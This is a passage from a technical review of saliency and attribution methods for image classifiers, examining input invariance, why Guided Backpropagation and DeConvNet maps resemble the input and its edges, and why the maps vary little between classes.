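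For neurons with a ReLU, however, PatternNet uses the two-component pattern a₊. Its numerator, as Kindermans and colleagues published it, is E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y], where E₊ averages over the inputs that activate the neuron and E over all inputs. Replacing x with x + m turns this into

E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y] + m·(E₊[y] − E[y])

The last term is zero only if E₊[y] equals E[y]. But the average of the positive outputs is higher than the average of all outputs unless the neuron is active for every image. Re-estimating the patterns on the shifted data therefore makes a₊ depend on the shift.

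For example, let the input be x = (y, 0), where y is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the weights be w = (1, 0). Then E₊[xy] = (1, 0) and E[y] = 0, so a₊ = (1, 0). Shifting the data by m = (0, 1) leaves the bias unchanged, because wᵀm = 0, but changes both E₊[xy] and a₊ to (1, 1). For an active input, PatternNet now shows the second pixel as strongly as the first, although the second pixel is the same in every image and has a weight of zero.

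PatternAttribution's result stays the same in this example because the method multiplies the pattern by the weights, and (1, 0) ⊙ (1, 1) is still (1, 0), but the method is not input invariant in general. A shift of (1, 1) affects a₊ in the same way as the distractor with a nonzero average in the earlier two-pixel example, where PatternAttribution's rule changes from (1, 0) to (2, −1).

Only the first layer's patterns change, because all later layers receive the same inputs in both networks. But every part of the map passes through the first layer to reach the pixels, so if the shift were a drawing of a cat, re-estimated patterns could make the cat appear in a PatternNet map.

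Estimating the patterns once and using them for both networks avoids the problem, and is reasonable because the weights are the same. The patterns, gates and switches are then unchanged, so the map is too. Subtracting the average image from the data before estimating the patterns also works, because it removes any constant shift. Using E₊[y] in place of E[y] would also remove the shift, but that formula is undefined when the output is the same for all active inputs, as in the first example above.

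Kindermans and colleagues do not say how they obtained the second network's patterns. Reusing the first network's patterns would explain why the two networks' maps were identical. Whether PatternNet satisfies input invariance thus depends on whether estimating the patterns counts as part of the method.

### Should the baseline move with the data?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, raises a different objection to the finding that the attribution methods fail. The paper argues that the comparison of baselines is unfair, because the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline stays fixed. When Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift and moved the zero baseline by the same amount, the map stayed the same.

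The small network gives the same result. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients produces the map (6, −5) for the original network and (3, 0) for the second. If the baseline shifts with the data, to (−1, −1), the second network's map is also (6, −5).

The objection also applies to Gradient times Input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that this method is Integrated Gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero. The baseline is implicit, so the formula has no baseline term to adjust.

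Tan also tried a cross-shaped shift and reports that the map changed even when the zero baseline received the same shift. This conflicts with the algebra. Since f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x, each point on the line from the shifted baseline to the shifted image has the same gradient as the corresponding point in the original network. The difference between image and baseline is also unchanged, so Integrated Gradients must give the same map for any m. Perhaps the biases or the baseline in that experiment did not receive exactly the same shift as the images.

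The underlying question in the dispute over fairness is what zero represents. In the original MNIST encoding, zero is black, the colour of the background, but after the shift by −1 it is white, the colour of the digit. A method that multiplies by the pixel's value therefore gives the background no importance in the original encoding and the digit almost none after the shift. The same problem occurs with photographs. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that maps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

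One can therefore argue that both maps are correct, because the first compares the image with a black one and the second compares it with a white one. On this view, the maps can differ without either being wrong, just as the same temperature is 20 in Celsius and 293 in kelvin.

Kindermans and colleagues would accept much of this. They object that the method leaves the choice of baseline to the user, who often does not know what the choice implies. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for image recognition and a vector of zeros for text, but it is hard to see what a vector of zeros stands for in a text network. The shift test is good evidence that the baseline matters and that people should report it by what it depicts, as "black" rather than "zero". It is weaker evidence that the attribution methods are wrong, because the maps agree once the baseline depicts the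 same thing in both networks.

Kindermans and colleagues also note that normalising the data before computing the map would let many of the methods pass the test. Subtracting the average image removes every constant shift, while subtracting a single average brightness removes only uniform shifts. But normalisation amounts to choosing a baseline, since Gradient times Input compares each image with the average image once that average has been subtracted.

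Tan proposes searching for the input on which the model's class prediction is least certain and using it as the baseline. In principle, this baseline shifts with the data, because shifting the data and the biases also shifts the least certain input. But if the search covers only uniform grey images, the baseline cannot shift correctly when the shift is an image of a cross or a cat.

In Tan's evaluation, passing the shift test was not associated with better maps. Tan removed the highest-ranked pixels from MNIST digits and measured how much less certain the network became. On a fully connected network, the zero baseline had an average score of 0.272, while the black baseline, which passes the uniform test, averaged 0.250. The maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321, but Tan also used it to fill in the removed pixels, which probably favoured it.

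### Other transformations

A constant shift is one of many input changes that a network can cancel. Kindermans and colleagues say they aimed to find at least one transformation that misleads saliency methods, not to cover every such transformation. Another equally simple transformation reverses some of the results.

Suppose we double the first pixel of every image and halve all the weights that apply to it. The small network's input then changes from (2, 1) to (4, 1), its first filter becomes (0.5, −1), and all its activations stay the same.

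| | Original | First pixel doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (1.5, −5) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (4, −4) | (2, −4) |
| Gradient times Input | (6, −5) | (6, −5) |

When the input is rescaled, Gradient times Input stays the same, while the gradient and Guided Backpropagation change. If every pixel doubled, the values in their maps would halve, and this would be invisible after scaling for display. But preprocessing commonly divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, which scales the channels by different factors.

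Shifting the zero of the pixel scale changes the output of Gradient times Input, while rescaling the pixels changes the gradient and the output of Guided Backpropagation. The 2017 test checks only the effect of a shift, so it makes the signal methods look more robust than they are.

PatternAttribution also passes under rescaling if one re-estimates the patterns. The pattern's value for the first pixel then doubles while the weight halves, so their product stays the same. A PatternNet map doubles at that pixel, which is correct for a method that estimates pixel values. Both methods need re-estimated patterns to pass under rescaling, although re-estimating the patterns after a shift can make the methods fail.

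The test is also harder to run on convolutional networks, for which the signal methods were designed. In the fully connected MNIST network, each neuron has its own bias, which can cancel the effect of any shift on that neuron. In a convolutional layer, all positions share one bias per filter, so the bias cannot cancel a cat-shaped shift, which adds different amounts at different positions. Even a uniform shift cannot be cancelled at the borders if the network pads the image with zeros, as many do, because the zeros do not shift with the image.

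Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, also object that earlier studies relied mostly on simple transformations such as small shifts. They keep the same network and change only the input, using transformations that, by design, don't change the network's output. For example, some networks classify a heart recording the same way wherever the recording starts. If the recording shifts by a second, the saliency map should shift by a second too, a property called equivariance.

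Crabbé and van der Schaar measured equivariance by the average similarity between the saliency map of the transformed input and the original map after the same transformation, where 1 means perfect agreement. They tested time series, images, text, graphs and three-dimensional point clouds. Saliency methods with random baselines, such as Gradient Shap, often scored below 1. For gradient-based methods, they could guarantee equivariance if the transformation only rearranges the inputs and leaves the baseline unchanged. Moving pixels around leaves a uniformly black baseline image unchanged but alters random noise.

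They also studied networks that ignore a transformation only approximately. As one image classifier trained, its predictions stayed almost unaffected by rotations and reflections, but its gradient maps soon stopped following these transformations. Networks rarely cancel a change in the input as exactly as the one with the adjusted biases. A network that has learned to ignore brightness will probably do so only approximately, so the input invariance results for exact cancellation may not apply to its maps.

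### Later uses of the shift test

Later work has mostly tried to replace visual comparison with a number. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) expresses input invariance as the distance between the map for x and the map for x + c, where c is a constant, so zero is the best result. Its notation uses the same network f for both maps. Read literally, this is a different test, because without new biases the network itself responds to the shift. For example, subtracting 3 from both pixels of the small network's input without changing the biases raises the output from 1 to 4 and changes the gradient from (3, −5) to (4, −4). The 2017 definition allows a map to change in such a case.

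*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the shift to measure "invariance". It compares the two maps by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pixels from least to most important. This suits maps used to find the most important pixels, but it misses changes that preserve the order. For example, adding the same amount to every value in the map still gives a perfect correlation.

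*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) generalises the idea further, to the average change in a map over a range of permitted transformations. It warns that the ranking of methods can depend on how one measures the change. Suppose one method's maps always change by 2, while another's change by 0 half the time and by 3 the other half. The second method is more stable if one averages the changes (1.5 against 2), but less stable if one squares them first (4.5 against 4).

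*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest recent framework for evaluating explanations. It reviews 362 publications that propose evaluation measures and sorts the measures into 41 groups, none of which is named after input invariance. It also classifies measures by what they alter, with separate levels for changing the input and changing the model. The original shift test changes both at once, so it does not fit neatly into either level.

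One group of related measures, with 19 publications, checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. By comparison, 75 publications propose measures that remove or alter the inputs an explanation ranks as important, and 119 use data for which the correct explanation is known.

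## Why the maps resemble the input image and its edges

A Guided Backpropagation map often looks like a cleaned-up drawing of the input image. Nie and colleagues found that a network with random weights can produce such a drawing too, so the likeness does not have to come from anything the network has learned. They derived this result for a small network and then tested it on larger ones.

### How random weights return a patch

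The network in the derivation has three layers: the image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and the class scores. The convolutional layer applies N filters to every patch of the image. If yⱼ is the j-th patch and wᵢ the i-th filter, the score for one class is

S = Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ · max(0, wᵢᵀyⱼ)

where Vᵢⱼ is the upper weight that connects filter i at patch j to the score. There are no biases. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. Guided Backpropagation sends the following sum back to patch j:

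Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢⱼ) · 1[wᵢᵀyⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average of its terms. The average follows in three steps:

1. The backward ReLU sets the negative upper weights to zero. The average of the result, counting the zeros, is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. Before this step the average was zero.
2. The forward gate keeps only filters with wᵢᵀyⱼ > 0, which point less than 90° away from the patch. The parts of these filters at right angles to the patch are negative as often as positive, so they average zero. The part along the patch is always positive. The average filter, again counting zeros for the blocked ones, is therefore c/√(2π) times yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, where ‖yⱼ‖ is the length (norm) of the patch as a vector.
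3. The upper weights are independent of the filters, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, (c²/2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖.

To see how the selection works, suppose a two-pixel patch is (3, 1) and there are four filters, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The gate keeps the first two, which add up to (1, 1) and only roughly resemble the patch. Adding four diagonal filters of the same length gives eight, of which four pass, and their sum is closer, at about (2.4, 1). None of the individual filters resembles the patch, but the image affects the map by determining which filters the gate keeps.

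The upper weights have the same positive average for every class after the backward ReLU, so the result does not depend on the class. The whole map is the sum of the contributions of all patches at their positions, and Nie and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 1 that it is approximately the input image x.

### What happens to the brightness of each patch

The derivation yields x only approximately. Step 3 divides each patch by its own norm, so a dark patch ends up as strong as a bright one. Nie and colleagues remove this factor at the end of the proof by assuming that all patches have the same norm, and they also ignore the borders of the image, where fewer patches overlap. Real photographs do not satisfy the first assumption, since a patch of night sky has a much smaller norm than a patch of snow.

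Keeping the norms changes the result considerably. Consider part of a long row of grey pixels with a step from 1 to 4, and patches of three neighbouring pixels. Each pixel belongs to three patches. The formula multiplies the pixel by the sum of 1/‖yⱼ‖ over those patches, which gives, apart from a constant factor:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
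| Map | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Away from the step, the input's bright pixels are no brighter in the map than its dark ones, so the only visible structure is around the step. Guided Backpropagation on a random network therefore recovers the image with local differences in strength evened out, which is enough to make edges stand out.

The quantity evened out depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a patch's norm mostly measures its brightness. If preprocessing has subtracted an average image, the norm measures how strongly the patch departs from that average, which is closer to contrast. In both cases the pattern within a patch remains, including the ratio between its colour channels.

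Nie and colleagues judged the recovered images by eye, and a viewer would probably recognise a cat equally well in an exact copy and in an evened-out one. Their pictures therefore support the claim that the image comes back, but not that it comes back unchanged.

### Why the gradient gives noise and DeConvNet needs pooling

The same averages explain the other two methods. For the network without pooling they are:

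| Method | Average upper weight | Average filter | Average map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.4c towards the patch | 0 |
| DeConvNet | 0.4c | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c towards the patch | evened-out image |

The gradient uses the forward gate, so the filters it keeps tend to align with the patch. But it multiplies them by upper weights that are negative as often as positive, so their contributions cancel. DeConvNet has positive upper weights but no forward gate, so it adds up all the filters, including those that point away from the patch. In both cases only random fluctuations remain, and Nie and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that these are approximately normally distributed. The variance of the gradient's noise does depend on the image, but far too weakly for the image to be visible.

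Adding filters makes only the Guided Backpropagation map resemble the input image more closely. The part of this map that reproduces the image grows in proportion to the number of filters, N, while the random fluctuations grow with the square root of N, so quadrupling N doubles the ratio of image to noise. The gradient and DeConvNet maps have no such part.

With max-pooling, the switches partly replace DeConvNet's missing forward gates, and Nie and colleagues infer that it then behaves much like Guided Backpropagation. For their three-layer network, this is only roughly true even on average. A pooling window sends each filter's value back to exactly one of its positions. Random filters average zero, so the average filters at the window's positions, counting a filter as zero wherever it was not selected, must also add up to zero. DeConvNet therefore recovers the differences between the patches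 in a window, and on average it recovers nothing where the patches are all alike. This makes its picture even more like an edge map than that of Guided Backpropagation, which also returns patches from uniform areas because its gates remove the windows in which no neuron was active.

Neither theorem covers PatternNet, whose pictures also resemble the input but need a different explanation.

### Why small filters matter

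The number of filters needed for a clear image grows with the number of values in a patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that for a 3×3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 weights, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A neuron in a fully connected network receives the whole image as its patch. For a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, each neuron has about 150,000 weights, so a clear image would require an impractical number of neurons.

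Nie and colleagues applied the gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation to a photograph of a tabby cat, using two networks with random weights. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, which moved two pixels at a time, and the fully connected one had 4,096 hidden neurons. Only Guided Backpropagation on the convolutional network produced a recognisable cat, and every other combination gave noise. When they added max-pooling to the convolutional network, DeConvNet showed the cat too, while the gradient still gave noise and Guided Backpropagation still showed the cat.

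Guided Backpropagation produced better pictures on both networks as the layers grew, as the theory predicts, but the fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons still gave a worse picture than the convolutional network with 64 filters.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks from these numbers. Each of the 64 filters applies at roughly 12,000 positions, so the convolutional network has more than 700,000 hidden neurons. Nie and colleagues also shrank the photograph to 64×64 pixels for the fully connected network to save computation. By a rough calculation from the theory's assumptions, a pixel's clarity should depend on the number of neurons connected to it divided by the number of weights per neuron. The ratio is about 5 for the convolutional network (784 neurons, 147 weights) and about 6 for the fully connected one (70,000 neurons, 12,288 weights), so the two pictures should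 be about equally noisy. The convolutional picture may have looked better partly because it was larger, so the eye could average over more pixels.

Local connections still matter a great deal in practice. Because its neurons share weights, the convolutional network achieves this clarity with fewer than 10,000 filter weights, while the fully connected network needs about 860 million.

### Deeper networks

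Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper random networks by arguing that the values arriving at the first layer's ReLUs are roughly independent and average zero, like the upper weights in the three-layer network. They assume that the state of each gate is independent of any single weight of its neuron.

This step ignores a dependence used in Theorem 1: when a neuron's gate is open, its weights tend to align with its input. With that dependence included, a higher convolutional layer with enough filters also returns roughly its own input. That input has passed through a ReLU and contains no negative values, so the first layer receives mostly positive values. Positive values help recovery, so the conclusion for Guided Backpropagation is probably correct even though the argument for it is unsound.

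The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. On VGG-16 with random weights, Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise. Results on ResNet-50 were similar, except that the maps had a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues suspect that skip connections cause this texture but did not test the idea.

### What training removes from the picture

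With a trained VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation shows mainly the object's outlines and details. Much of the background is missing, so the map no longer reproduces the whole photograph.

Nie and colleagues explain this by the directions of the trained filters. Random filters point in all directions, so every patch activates about half of them. Trained filters cluster in a small part of the space of possible patches. In the first layer, many of them detect edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches in the same way.

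To find out which layers do this, they built partly trained networks in two ways. In the first, they loaded the trained weights from the bottom up to a certain layer and left the rest random. More of the background vanished as more convolutional layers were trained. Once the weights were trained up to the first layer of the fifth convolutional block, the map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's, even though all the fully connected layers were still random.

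They also did the reverse, randomising a single layer of the trained network:

| Randomised layer | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | blurry |
| First layer of the third block | clean, with much background |
| First layer of the fifth block | clean, without background |

The early layers thus have the largest effect. These results also show that the map depends on the model, because changing the convolutional weights changes which patches appear. But the comparisons are visual and cover only a handful of photographs. The randomisation tests measure how much the map changes when more of the network is random.

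A network may still carry information about a patch that is missing from the map. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a patch survives a single convolutional layer by fitting a linear decoder to reconstruct sampled input patches from the layer's output. In VGG-16, the decoder recovered nearly all of the patches' variance at the first layer, but only 10 to 40 per cent at the last.

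Training accounts for little of this loss. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the probed layer's trained weights with random ones and fitted a new decoder, the share of recovered variance rose by only 0.029 on average, and it rose in only 10 of the 13 layers. This result qualifies the idea that trained layers filter out patches. The background missing from a Guided Backpropagation map may still be largely recoverable from the activations, even though the backward pass does not reproduce it.

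Another of their experiments better fits the explanation based on filter directions. They set the biases of random filters so that each filter was active as often as its trained counterpart. In VGG-16, this lowered the recovered share by 0.068, more than the full effect of training. Copying only the directions of the trained weights (their singular vectors) raised it by 0.029. The trained filters' activation rates therefore seem to discard part of the input, while their directions make up for some of the loss.

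*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the maps, arguing that they represent the input information the network used in its decision rather than a score for each input. It also criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new.

The results from partly trained networks are hard to reconcile with the first claim. A VGG-16 with random fully connected layers cannot make sensible decisions, yet its map is almost the same as the trained network's. The map seems instead to show information that passed through the convolutional layers, whether or not the decision used it. The criticism of earlier theories is partly fair, since Springenberg and colleagues had already found that DeConvNet fails without switches. But the theory of Nie and colleagues also implies that a wide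 enough fully connected network should recover the image, and their experiment with growing layers partly supports this.

### Edges from a single filter

The theorem needs many filters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows that edges can appear with only one. Its network slides a single 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results to get the score. Let a be 1 where the gate is open and 0 where it is closed. Away from the borders, the gradient at a pixel is then

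∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

The gradient in this formula depends only on the filter and the nine gates around the pixel, not on the pixel values themselves. In a uniform area, these gates are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some gates are open and others closed, so the values differ. Since every upper weight is 1, the backward ReLU changes nothing, and Guided Backpropagation returns exactly the gradient. DeConvNet ignores the gates, so without pooling it gives the same value at every pixel away from the borders.

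A one-dimensional version is easy to calculate by hand. The image is the step (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the neuron at position i computes x(i+1) − x(i−1), which is possible at positions 2 to 5. The four responses are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so only the neurons at positions 3 and 4 are active. The score is their sum:

S = (x₄ − x₂) + (x₅ − x₃) = 2

Its gradient is (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0), which is non-zero only around the step.

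This follows the convention of Simonyan and colleagues, who treat a ReLU's gate as closed when its input is exactly zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* counts such a neuron as active, which would change the gradient to (−1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1). In a longer row, the non-zero values would then be at the two ends, with none at the step. Exact zeros are rare in a trained network because its neurons have biases, but the difference shows that the edges in a map depend on more than the image.

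The sign of the bias also determines which steps appear in the map. With a bias of −0.5, the neurons in flat areas are inactive and the rising step appears. With a bias of 0.5, the neurons in flat areas and at the step are all active. In a long row, their contributions cancel everywhere except at the ends, so the rising step disappears. A falling step, from 1 to 0, appears with the positive bias and disappears with the negative one.

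The map also treats faint edges differently from an edge detector. If the step rises to 100 instead of 1, the responses x(i+1) − x(i−1) become a hundred times larger, but the gates and the gradient stay the same. A faint outline can therefore look as strong in the map as a sharp one. The patch norms even out edges in the same way in a network with many random filters.

### Comparisons with edge detectors

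Nie and colleagues also compared Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of an edge detector on three photographs. The detector subtracted from each pixel its neighbour on the left, which marks vertical edges. The results looked very similar at first glance, but Guided Backpropagation left out some of the background that the detector marked.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made a similar comparison on Inception v3, another convolutional network. Of the methods it tested, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output. It also multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which removed everything except the edges, and fed the result to the network. The Guided Backpropagation map looked much like the one for the original photograph. The edges alone are therefore enough to produce most of the map, but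 this does not show that the network uses only edges.

*Feature salience* provides more systematic evidence for DeConvNet. The study trained networks to tell cats from dogs and measured how much of each map's importance fell on a translucent watermark that brightened part of the image. It then repeated the experiment with new networks trained on images with inverted pixel values, where 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The absolute values of a Laplace filter's output are the same under both encodings because the edges are in the same places.

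Like the Laplace filter, DeConvNet gave the watermarked area more importance when the watermark was present, whether the pixels were encoded normally or inverted. The ε-LRP maps followed the pixel values, giving the area more importance in the normal encoding and less in the inverted one. A copy of the image would also have followed the pixel values, so a DeConvNet map of a trained network does not simply copy the image.

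DeConvNet's maps did depend on the model, however. The kind of training data explained 31 per cent of the variation in the importance of the watermarked area, compared with zero for the Laplace filter. Most of this effect came from networks trained without watermarks, whose maps gave the area more importance than those of the other networks. Whether the watermark helped to predict the class or was merely present in half the images of each class explained only 2 per cent, although someone looking for a misused watermark would need to see that difference. The study did not test Guided Backpropagation or PatternNet.

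### Image recovery and the shift test

Adding a constant pattern to the image does not change the Guided Backpropagation map when the biases cancel the shift. This input invariance may seem to contradict image recovery, because if the method recovers its input, the added pattern should also appear in the map.

Guided Backpropagation recovers the unshifted image, which the second network never received, because it recovers the image from the gates rather than the pixels. The second network's changed biases keep every gate in the same state as in the first network, so a gate is open exactly when its filter points towards the original patch y. The average of the filters with open gates therefore points along y, not along the shifted patch y + m.

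An edge detector has no biases that could cancel a shift, but a uniform shift does not affect it anyway, because subtracting neighbouring pixels removes any constant. The step image shows where the two part ways. Suppose each of the four neurons has its own bias, as in a fully connected layer, and the edge detector is again x(i+1) − x(i−1):

| Shift | Shifted image | Edge detector, positions 2 to 5 | Guided Backpropagation |
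|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0) |
| −1 everywhere | (−1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2) | (−1, 0, 2, 1) | (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0) |

The uniform shift changes neither the edge detector's output nor the Guided Backpropagation map. The striped shift in the last row adds the edges of the stripes to the edge detector's output, while Guided Backpropagation still shows only the original step.

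The checkered pattern used by Kindermans and colleagues would therefore have distinguished Guided Backpropagation from an edge detector, which would draw the outlines of the boxes. They reported Guided Backpropagation maps only for the uniform shift, which could not distinguish the two. Guided Backpropagation maps resemble edge maps, but they are not edge maps of the image that the network receives.

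Even the checkered pattern would not show that a map reflects anything the network has learned. The argument about the gates holds for any weights, so a network with random weights and matching biases would also pass the same test exactly.

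## Why the maps change little from class to class

We can check whether a map depends on the network's decision by computing the map for another class. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same, neither can show why the network preferred one class over the other. Selvaraju and colleagues saw this with Guided Backpropagation on a photograph of both animals. Other experiments found the same problem in DeConvNet, PatternNet and several attribution methods, though not always for the same reason.

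### Starting from another neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, ran the backward pass on AlexNet with the forward gates and max-pooling switches from a single photograph of a house. They changed only the starting point, which was the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random, or a random non-negative mixture of all the neurons. They tested DeConvNet, the gradient and DeSaliNet, which uses the same rule at the ReLUs as Guided Backpropagation. The maps barely differed between starting points, especially when the pass started from the class scores.

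This result weakens the case for the original use of DeConvNet. Zeiler and Fergus picked the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, so the switches came from images that were already typical of that neuron. A dog's face could appear in the picture for a dog-face neuron even if DeConvNet would have drawn the same face for any other neuron in that position. The choice of neuron does determine which area the picture covers, because a neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only part of the image. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this area depends on the architecture and is the same with random weights.

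The maps did locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the map of the highest-scoring class to a segmentation program, which cut out the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They scored the result by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover together. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1 per cent, DeSaliNet 55.6 and DeConvNet 48.3. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture scored 46.3, so much of each method's score was due to the segmentation program.

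Of the 445 kinds of object in these photographs, 230 were not among the network's training classes, so the maps were useful even for objects that had no class score. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the gradient and DeSaliNet emphasise whatever foreground object the network detected in the forward pass, and that this information comes mainly from the gates and switches. DeConvNet does not use the gates, which may be why it did little better than the blob.

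### Starting from another class

Nie and colleagues measured how much the maps depend on the class, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each class on VGG-16, scaled the two maps and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for gradient maps than for DeConvNet or Guided Backpropagation maps, both in the trained network and in one with random weights.

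Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as evidence that the gradient is sensitive to the class, although Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradient pictures also barely changed. Both observations may be correct. Two gradient maps can form the same fuzzy cloud over an object while their individual pixels differ, and the distance between the maps depends on every pixel. Two unrelated noise patterns of length 1, for example, are about 1.4 apart. The large distance shows that the gradient responds to the chosen class, but it doesn't show that the gradient marks pixels a person would associate with that class. The distance was also large in the random network, whose class scores mean nothing.

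Another test used an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. After a tiny change to every pixel, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

This is clear evidence that the two signal methods did not show what had changed the decision. It is weaker evidence for the gradient, because a small change to the image can change a deep network's gradient a lot even if the predicted class stays the same. An equally small random change that left the prediction at "panda" would have been a useful control. The test also used only one photograph.

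Nie and colleagues explain the insensitivity by the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. They treat the map for class k as a sum over the neurons m of that layer,

map for class k ≈ Σₘ uₘₖGₘ, with uₘₖ ≥ 0

where Gₘ is the map for neuron m alone and uₘₖ is the value that reaches this neuron through the backward ReLUs. If all the Gₘ are nearly the same, every class receives the same map apart from its scale. As evidence, they picked two neurons in the layer and showed that the histograms of their weights look alike.

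The histograms do not support this conclusion. The weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but point in opposite directions. The same argument would also apply to the gradient, but if the maps Gₘ were the same there, gradient maps for different classes could differ only in scale and sign, and they differ in more than that. The earlier finding that a VGG-16 with random fully connected layers gives almost the same Guided Backpropagation map is much better evidence that these layers hardly matter. The backward ReLU must be part of the reason, since the gradient does respond to the class.

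### How a backward pass loses its starting point

A linear backward rule multiplies the signal by one matrix per layer, so the map is the product of these matrices and a starting vector that is zero except at the chosen class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed that a long product of matrices with no negative entries tends towards a matrix of rank one.

A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by a starting vector v gives c(γᵀv), which is always a multiple of c because γᵀv is a single number. The class can therefore change the strength of the map, and in some cases its sign, but not its pattern. Scaling the map for display removes the difference in strength.

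The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how quickly this can happen. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of the two signals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Multiplications | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
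| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The difference between the two signals is (1, −1) in every row, while the part they share triples each time.

 The difference is all that distinguishes the two classes, and it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the signal.

A rotation does not have this effect. Rotating by 90 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0), and the two signals stay at right angles after any number of rotations. The rotation matrix, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), contains a negative number.

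The proof tracks the widest angle between the columns of the product. The columns of A₁A₂ are combinations of the columns of A₁ with non-negative weights, so they lie inside the cone spanned by the columns of A₁. Each further matrix can narrow the cone but cannot widen it. Sixt and colleagues assume that the matrices approach a limit, and they exclude limits with a zero column or with two columns at right angles. Without such conditions the cone might not narrow at all, since the identity matrix is non-negative but leaves every vector unchanged.

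The theorem must also exclude matrices that have a column with only one non-zero entry, a condition that appears only at the end of the proof. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) meets the stated conditions, but it leaves (1, 0) unchanged while turning (0, 1) towards (1, 1), so the two signals stay at least 45 degrees apart. This exception is unlikely to matter in a fully connected layer, where each neuron usually receives positive contributions from many inputs.

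A theorem about infinite products does not apply directly to a network with 16 layers of weights, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. With non-negative matrices, the signals converged exponentially fast to a single direction, reaching it to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

Convolutions slow this alignment. A 1×1 filter never mixes neighbouring positions, so the signals align separately at each position. Overlapping 3×3 filters mix positions gradually. In the last block of ResNet-50, where the grid is only 7×7, a few such filters are enough to connect most of the image.

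### Which attribution methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies directly to the z⁺-rule, which divides a neuron's value among the inputs that contribute positively, in proportion to their contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a neuron, their shares are 3/4, 0 and 1/4. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the LRP variant α1β0 all use this rule after ReLU layers.

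Other LRP variants also pass on negative shares. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1. For α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs above receive 1.5, −1 and 0.5. The theorem no longer applies because the matrices contain negative numbers, but a few of them don't necessarily prevent convergence. The basic LRP rule does not converge, because in ReLU networks with max-pooling it equals Gradient times Input, and the gradient does not converge.

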